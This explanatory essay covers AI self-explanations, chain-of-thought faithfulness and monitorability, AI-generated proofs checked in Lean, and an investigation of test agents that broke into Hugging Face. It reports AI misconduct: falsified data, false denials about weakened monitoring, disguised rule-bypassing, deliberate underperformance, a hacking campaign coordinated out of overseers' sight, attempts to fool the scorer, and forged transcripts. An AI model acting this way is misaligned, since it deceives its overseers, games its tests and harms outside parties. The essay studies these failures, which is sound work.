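Specialists need a long time to trace a single word through a model's neurons, but anyone can ask a chatbot to explain itself. Language models give two kinds of account of their own behaviour. One is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The other is the explanation it gives afterwards, when asked why it answered as it did.

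A model's chain of thought becomes part of its input as it writes, so those words can help produce the answer. An explanation given afterwards cannot affect that answer. It can be reliably accurate only if the model still has information about what produced the answer and uses that information in the explanation.

### Explanations after the fact

In the study that traced the steps from Dallas to Austin, Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed a different method, in which one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human texts and learned to do arithmetic through adjustments to its parameters, so its explanation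 need not match its method.

Later rounds of training can widen the gap between a model's stated reason and its real one, because an acceptable reason may score better. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the research organisation Apollo Research gave the model a simulated research task, and it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In a real incident, another OpenAI agent falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring.

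Asking a model for an explanation is still useful because the reply may point to something the reader can look up, such as a contract clause or an error message. The reader can then check the answer without trusting the model's account of how it reached it.

### Sincere but false reasons in people

People also sincerely give false reasons for their choices, which psychologists call confabulation. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

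In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice by citing a feature, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

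Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by drawing on common beliefs about what usually causes such choices, rather than by observing the actual cause. These explanations therefore tend to be right when the real cause is an obvious one. Claude's account of its addition fits this pattern. If the pattern holds for models generally, their explanations will be most accurate when an outsider could have guessed the cause, and least accurate for the strange behaviour that investigators most want to understand.

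The comparison is imperfect because the shoppers were presumably sincere, and nobody has a good way to establish whether a model is. For models, "confabulation" can therefore describe only a pattern of errors. Models are also easier to experiment on, since researchers can change one detail of a question and ask it again, whereas a shopper who is asked again has already seen the stockings.

### Planting a hint

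Researchers measure whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

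A later experiment of the same kind, *Lie to Me* (2026), found much higher rates of faithfulness, though it used different questions and hints. The rates also depended heavily on how the transcripts were judged. A Claude Sonnet model judged 69.7% of them faithful, while a second method, which combined text-matching rules with another model, judged 82.6% faithful. For hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Judging is difficult partly because a model can mention a hint and then argue for the answer on other grounds, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as faithful.

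Models in *Lie to Me* acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so someone who read only the answers would have missed many of these acknowledgments. Astra's results do not always follow this pattern. OpenAI tested it on health questions, with a patient's opinion as the planted influence. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The shift appeared only across many runs, as a change in how often Astra gave each answer, so nobody could tell from a single run whether the opinion had mattered.

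A chain of thought can also mention an action but describe it misleadingly. In coding tasks that tempted models to break a rule, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the rule, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code tidying. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, and the wording may have been no more calculated than the reasons the shoppers gave.

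### When a model has to write its working down

Many safety researchers still value the chain of thought because a model needs it to solve hard problems. A model has a limited number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that to go further, the model writes down an intermediate result and takes it back in as input. If a model can manage ten steps in one pass and a problem needs forty in a row, it has to write something down at least three times, and what it writes must include whatever the later steps need. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives this as one of two reasons why reading models' reasoning works. The other is that models struggled to suppress information even when told to.

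When a question is easy, we can't assume that a model's written reasoning led to its answer. A model that can name the capital of Texas in one pass may write a paragraph of reasoning first, but it might have given the same answer without it.

Training also affects what a model's reasoning text reveals. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, tries to reward the results of reasoning without judging the reasoning text, so that training does not directly reward hiding a bad intention there. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading this text can reveal misbehaviour far better than looking at actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from rival companies, recommended further work on the method but accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

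A model can need its written steps to reach an answer and still not say why it chose them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation whose last step was to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. Claude couldn't work out the cosine and wrote that it was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The steps did lead to the answer, but the graph of the model's computation showed that Claude had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. A hard question may force a model to write down its algebra without making it disclose where it got the answer. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

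The range of tasks that require written steps is also shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on competition maths problems when they wrote no steps. Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, and Astra had the same rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes. The institute warned that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training, but even half that figure would be a large increase.

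Models have also gained more control over their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of control as reassuring. One test asks a model to follow an arbitrary rule in its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. This doesn't show that Astra disguises its reasoning in ordinary use, but readers can no longer assume that a model is unable to shape its reasoning text and treat the text as candid for that reason.

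### "Craft", "vantage" and "marinade"

Even a candid chain of thought may be hard to read. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research has read an unusual amount of raw reasoning, most of it from OpenAI's models. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he describes a private vocabulary that includes "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade". In one transcript from partway through its training, OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might rely on "memory of glimpsed task from vantage of myself". "Craft" is fairly easy to interpret, since it usually comes just before the model composes an answer. Overall, Schoen thinks the odd words make good sense about a third of the time.

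At the start of training, these words were about as common as in web pages from 2017, but their use then rose sharply. Models used them even more often when answering difficult science questions than in alignment tests, which counts against the idea that the words are a code for hiding misbehaviour. Schoen's team hoped to write a dictionary, but the meanings changed with context and during training. For instance, "watchers" might at first refer to something inside the task that checks an answer, and later more often to someone outside who judges the model. Asking the model doesn't help, because when someone quotes its odd words in the conversation, it replies as though it had never used them.

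His best guess is that the vocabulary is shorthand, like hurried notes on a phone. Training doesn't push the reasoning back towards standard English, so the language drifts. He would worry more about very clear reasoning, because it could mean that training had taught the model to make its thoughts look acceptable. That is a fair point about honesty, but the messy text is still hard to read. The AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases of unclear meaning. The institute could still generally follow the text, and it expected some of the unclear phrases to make sense in context.

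Ordinary users face another obstacle because companies often show them a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. Schoen recalls a model complaining that a challenge was annoying, while the summary called it exciting.

### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought were also shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. This accounted for most of the drop in how much a second model could learn from reading them. When Astra wrote at length, the difference largely disappeared on most tests.

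Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also made it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique, known as recurrent depth, feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, sometimes repeatedly, before the model writes anything (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). Each loop adds steps that produce no text. If loops doubled the ten steps in the earlier example to twenty, the model would need to write something down only once to solve the forty-step problem.

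OpenAI disputes the report. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki's reply that the depth of computation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He also said that models' reasoning was becoming harder to read for reasons unrelated to architecture. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says Astra does write out its reasoning less often, but that nobody intended this. In his essay, Pachocki gives three causes: reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better initial training lets them do more without writing.

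Both accounts agree that Astra reveals less, but they differ over why. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can't be doing anything like a long hidden chain of thought between written words. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that the model uses little recurrence, but argues that the decline is too steep for general progress alone to explain.

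In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and so does better text prediction. That makes The Information's account plausible as a general mechanism, but doesn't show how much recurrence contributed in Astra's case. The best test would be to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops. The researchers expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, so removing the loops would probably not solve the problem for long.

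### How much weight can the words bear?

A model's failure to mention a cause is weaker evidence than a mention of it. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% probability that a hint changed an answer. Suppose the model mentions the hint in 39% of cases where it mattered, as DeepSeek R1 did, and in 2% of cases where it didn't (an illustrative figure). If the chain of thought mentions the hint, the probability that it mattered rises to about 95%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 38%. With the higher rate from *Lie to Me*, 82.6%, it would fall to about 15%. An investigator therefore needs a rate measured on the model in question, preferably on similar tasks.

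In longer reasoning, a mention is weaker evidence of why a model acted, because models consider many things that don't affect what they do. The AI Security Institute studied a group of simulated cybersecurity tasks in which Astra considered the limits of its assignment every time but still often went beyond them. Schoen describes chains of thought that explore one idea after another, backtrack and then settle on an answer for no evident reason. When researchers rewrote individual sentences and let the model continue, they found that several sentences had influenced the answer.

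A model's stated reasons are most useful as a list of possible causes to test. Apollo studied cases in which models deliberately did badly on a test, and in 50–60% of them the transcript contained five or more reasons, such as confusing instructions or a belief that the user wanted the model to fail. The researchers then removed the possible causes one at a time and reran the test. According to Schoen, quoted by Cognitive Revolution, the models underperformed only when their own deployment or capabilities were at stake. An explanation based on the transcripts alone could have wrongly attributed the behaviour to confusing instructions.

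## Can a result be trusted when nobody understands how it was reached?

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on what its author says about it. Its correctness doesn't depend on who found it or whether anyone understands it, so mathematics is the clearest test of whether people can trust a result they can't explain. This became a practical problem in the autumn of 2026, because AI systems were proving famous conjectures faster than people could read the proofs.

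### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. No paper accompanied the note, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Bernhard Riemann hypothesised in 1859 that every point where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from trivial cases at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If this is true, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

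The proof was about 17 million lines long, in 175,187 files written in Lean. Lean is a programming language for stating mathematics so precisely that a fairly small program, the kernel, can check every step against the rules of logic.

Alpöge could describe the strategy from the start. It is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. The method shows that an equation has few solutions by building a polynomial that has each solution as a root many times over. A polynomial can't have more roots than its degree, counting repeats, so there can't be many solutions. But repeated roots involve derivatives, and whole numbers have nothing quite like a derivative. Alpöge and Claude worked around this by chaining together operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one more repetition. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which is about a thousand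 lifts for a sum over the numbers up to a million.

Much of the detail was beyond Alpöge, though. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*) and admitted that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

### What the checkers confirmed

The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and a leading advocate of Lean, had set out nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. The formal statement has to match the theorem people care about, the code has to compile, the code has to prove exactly that statement, and every step has to be valid.

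Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output file. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and found that they matched. Lean lets authors assume things without proof, so a careless or dishonest author could assume the hard part. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he scanned all the files for hidden assumptions and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

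Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checking program went through the entire exported proof in under four minutes on a machine running 64 threads. A person reading one line every ten seconds, for 40 hours a week, would need more than 20 years.

Proof checkers can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens when you repeatedly halve even numbers, and triple odd ones and add 1. The disproof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the disproof happened to exploit both.

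If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one proof in ten thousand, both will accept the same bad proof only once in a hundred million, provided that errors turn up at random. They may not turn up at random when an AI system searches hard for anything a checker will accept, because that search can lead it to the errors. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

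The developers fixed the kernel quickly and have since added stronger checkers. One of these, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under heavy human supervision. The Riemann proof also passed Lean's official kernel and nanoda, so the verdict doesn't depend only on Claude checking its own work.

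### Somebody has to read the statement

No proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine at first: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is not equal to *c*^*n*. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Lean would reject any proof of that statement. A mistake in the other direction would be more dangerous, because it could leave a statement that has a valid proof but is much weaker than the theorem people wanted.

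The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for a person to check. Suppose the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the trivial cases −2, −4, −6 and so on. Then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition of the zeta function is in Mathlib, where experts had examined it long before anyone had a proof. So the part that humans had to read was tiny compared with the part that only machines checked.

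A formally checked proof may not establish what readers think it does. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He also looked at the hundreds of AI-generated papers that OpenAI released in October. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have thought it did.

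### How much of the length was necessary?

The Riemann proof is a less clear example than it first seems of the middle form of the thesis, in which a full account exists but is too long for anyone to follow. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but within days he admitted that this was a joke and that he had padded it on purpose, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, of which he wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

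He was right about the Lean code, at least. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau posted a rewritten version made with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 of the original length. Rubinstein checked that version too, and all six checkers he ran accepted it. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about five working weeks instead of 20 years.

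Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one, presumably because dense code is harder to follow. So shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it more legible, and ten seconds a line is surely too optimistic for the compact edition.

Line counts also mislead when a long formal proof follows an argument that people already understand. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude also wrote, has about 13 million lines, of which some 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate. It follows a 1995 exposition that mathematicians wrote for other mathematicians, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). People had understood that proof for decades, and the length of the formal version comes largely from the formal detail.

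Nobody had produced a complete human-readable account of the Riemann proof by the end of November. The closest was a 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates, and reduces the inequality to thirteen further claims in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Usually, readers can't tell whether the missing parts of an explanation would hold up. This partial explanation is better than most because it marks what it takes from the Lean proof, so readers can rely on the checked code for those parts while someone works out how to explain them.

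Some proofs may not shrink like this. If a formula could give an upper limit on the length of any provable statement's shortest proof, based only on the statement's length, you could find out whether a statement was provable by trying every text up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every statement, so no such formula exists. Some short statements must therefore have only enormously long proofs. This is an obstacle to short explanations, but it doesn't identify which statements are affected, and a long first proof is poor evidence that a theorem has no short one. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini spent about 500 pages on an incomplete proof that there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824.

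### Other AI proofs from the same autumn

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis became understandable much faster. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. According to the hypothesis, any method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. In late October, OpenAI published an algorithm by its AI that needs fewer. Anthropic posted another, found by Claude, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which the preprint site Hexagon labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

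The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote about the news on 28 October in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that aimed for clarity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas and ChatGPT with extensive help in exploring and formalising them.

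Some AI proofs have needed less work. In November, an AI system proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture rules out a large quantum advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the result, and experts have read and understood the proof. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), the paper constructs a counterexample.

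| Result | First AI proof | Simpler version | Human understanding by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean, no paper | 76,000 lines after five days | The strategy and part of the argument |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | Paper with Lean proof | New proofs within days; 18-page elementary proof after a month | Good; people wrote simpler proofs |
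| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Proof with Lean certificate | Not needed for experts to follow it | Experts have understood it |
| Invariant subspace problem | Five-page paper | Already short | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument |

Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that when OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, hardly any human had understood any of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, on which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years. She told him that it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She complained partly that the paper kept mentioning earlier work without explaining its relevance. That is bad exposition, and an editor or a better model could fix it. But many of the less famous results may never find a reader with the time to do this, so the ones that attracted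 attention probably give too cheerful a picture.

Together, the proofs are good evidence that a result can arrive in a form people can't follow even when one they can follow exists. They don't support the strong form of the thesis. A proof built on ideas that no human mind could hold might look just like the first version of the Riemann proof, but that proof turned out to involve Stepanov's method and theta lifts, which mathematicians already knew about.

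### Does anyone have to survey a proof?

Philosophers were arguing about such results long before AI could prove interesting theorems. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 cases.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read all of it and see that it is correct. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem. Anyone who accepted the theorem therefore relied partly on a kind of experiment, namely running a computer and reading what it printed.

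Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to announce that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself. The other Martians trust him so much that they accept these results too, with the justification "Simon says". Tymoczko thought "by computer" was the same sort of justification, although we have much better grounds for trusting computers.

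Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. A new way of checking changes their methods but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that people who do long calculations by hand also rely on an empirical assumption, that they haven't made a mistake.

Teller's reply seems right to me for correctness, and a later proof supports it, because machine checking gave more certainty than human surveying had. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that the way greengrocers stack oranges packs spheres as tightly as possible. The proof relied on a great deal of computation, and after years of work the referees could say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales then led a project to produce a formal proof, which a computer could check completely. *What mathematicians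 should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists both the Kepler conjecture and the four-colour theorem among the results that now have formal proofs.

Simon's word is also quite different from a Lean proof. The Martians had to trust Simon, but anyone with a big enough computer can download the Riemann proof and run a checker on it, or write a new checker, instead of trusting Claude. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman still calls his belief in Lean results "basically an appeal to authority", and most people do have to take the checkers' verdict on trust. But they are trusting many people and programs that had ample opportunity to find a fault, which is much safer than trusting Simon.

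Readability can make people overconfident in a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a human-written attempt at the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Although nobody had read the proof Alpöge announced, it was more credible than Masullo's readable draft.

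None of this replaces understanding. McBurnett quotes Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Checking every step of a proof does not guarantee that someone knows why it holds, either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls being given a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad when he started graduate school in 1985. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. But when his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante proved it in a different way.

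The intuition that Fortnow lacked is useful in practice. Someone who knows why a theorem is true can often tell which changes to its assumptions would break it, or recognise another problem that the same idea would solve. Checking a proof in Lean confirms only the exact statement proved, not similar ones.

### Learning from something that knows more

Ted Chiang's very short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Enhanced "metahumans" have moved so far ahead that ordinary scientists no longer do original research. Instead they practise hermeneutics, interpreting what the metahumans publish, and take apart metahuman devices to work out the principles behind them. The editorial is oddly cheerful in tone and includes a reminder that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

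Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a discipline of "machine hermeneutics", which would interpret the work of AI systems as Chiang's scientists interpret that of the metahumans. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof already does something similar, although unlike Chiang's scientists, he could ask the machines for help, which was a great advantage.

Such work can succeed only if people can learn what the machines have learned, and chess provides some direct evidence on this. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They looked for patterns in its internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse alternatives. They then discarded patterns that were just as typical of human games and those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could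 not learn from examples.

The researchers collected positions that illustrated each remaining concept. Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves by themselves. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than they had at the start.

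This is encouraging, because these players were among the best in the world and must have had few simple things left to learn. But only four people took part, and without a comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The researchers also discarded any concept a weaker network couldn't learn, which left the most teachable ones. So some superhuman chess knowledge can pass to people, but the study doesn't show what fraction.

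The grandmasters learned from moves, not from verbal explanations. A player can get better at finding such moves without being able to state the concept behind them, much as most people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rule. That may be enough for a chess player, but not for a judge or minister who has to give reasons for a decision.

### Where there is no proof checker

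In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as writing that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Much of what people would like to ask a highly capable system can't be definitely tested, so his claim doesn't cover it.

A clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971. But a trial provides evidence only about the patients, doses and period it studied. If none of 3,000 patients suffers some serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, and a two-year trial will miss a harm that takes ten years to appear. Knowing how a drug works helps doctors guess where to look for such harms, and they lose that help when an AI system proposes a drug for reasons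 nobody can follow.

Policy recommendations are even harder to check. Suppose an AI system recommends a new pension law. People can't agree beforehand on what counts as success, as they can with the one-line Riemann statement, because they disagree about how much the young should pay for the old. The results will take decades to appear, and nobody can run the same country again without the law. In strategy, there is also an opponent who may change plans on learning of yours. A general can't determine whether a campaign will succeed by checking each step, because many steps depend on what the enemy does.

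Lean's greatest benefit may be that it makes the prover's motives irrelevant. Even if Claude had wanted to deceive everyone about the Riemann hypothesis, it would still have had to get a false proof past every checker. Without a checker, a government has to ask whether its adviser is competent and whether they share the same goals, and both are hard to establish when nobody can follow the adviser's reasoning. The government is in the same position as the 10th-century observer with the blueprint for an air conditioner, except that a country may have to live with a policy for 30 years before finding out whether it works.

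People can sometimes divide a recommendation into parts and check some of them. Economists could formally verify that a pension scheme stays solvent if the birth rate in 2050 is 1.6 births per woman, but no checker can confirm that the birth rate will be 1.6.

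## How much of the story can be recovered after an AI incident?

After an accident involving an AI system, as after a plane crash, investigators have to piece together the cause from records, and no proof checker can certify their account. The records may include everything the system wrote and did, and even a working copy of the system.

### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of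 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. In an estimated 30–40% of the tasks, getting the flag that way is impossible, which the benchmark's makers didn't intend. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

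The researchers worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's internal software store. The copy's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff.

### From an impossible task to Hugging Face

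The record starts on 8 July with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same software store, and that it could leave them messages there by creating folders with long names. Its first message asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages this way. They worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so any agent could produce the right flag without using the specified flaw.

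Submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and some searched data on Hugging Face for clues about it. On 10 July, one of them found working login details for the site. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

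Most of this is well supported, because METR could often match a message to the agents that wrote and read it, and see what each reader did next. It is hard to think of another explanation for the sudden rush to join.

The agents' motives are less certain. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had described their goal as stealing test solutions. AI software labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, but it also labelled 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR had no time to check the labels carefully. The labels also depend on chains of thought, which can include reasons that didn't affect what the agent did.

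Some parts of the story are missing altogether. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was. It also couldn't determine why some agents expected Hugging Face's servers to be connected to their practice programs.

The largest gap is the role of training. OpenAI restricted the investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, and none of the questions covered how the behaviour arose in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that its training may inadvertently have played a part. METR's account explains how the agents went from an impossible task to attacking Hugging Face, but not why they reacted that way. At least one agent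 reasoned that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, and nobody has explained why it behaved differently from the hundreds that joined.

OpenAI could also redact confidential material from the report. METR writes that it stands by its conclusions, but admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some judgement calls when drafting.

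### How the story changed with more records

On their first two visits, METR's researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited METR back and supplied a much fuller set. This time, the researchers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent.

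METR learned only on its third visit, from the fuller set of transcripts, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. In one case, an agent appears to tell its computer to print "REAL", but the transcript shows the result as "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain something similar.

All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automated scorer. Its searches found only rare, weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. METR can't rule out a perfect forgery, which would leave nothing to find, but it thinks one is unlikely because agents capable of it would probably have left some partly successful attempts behind.

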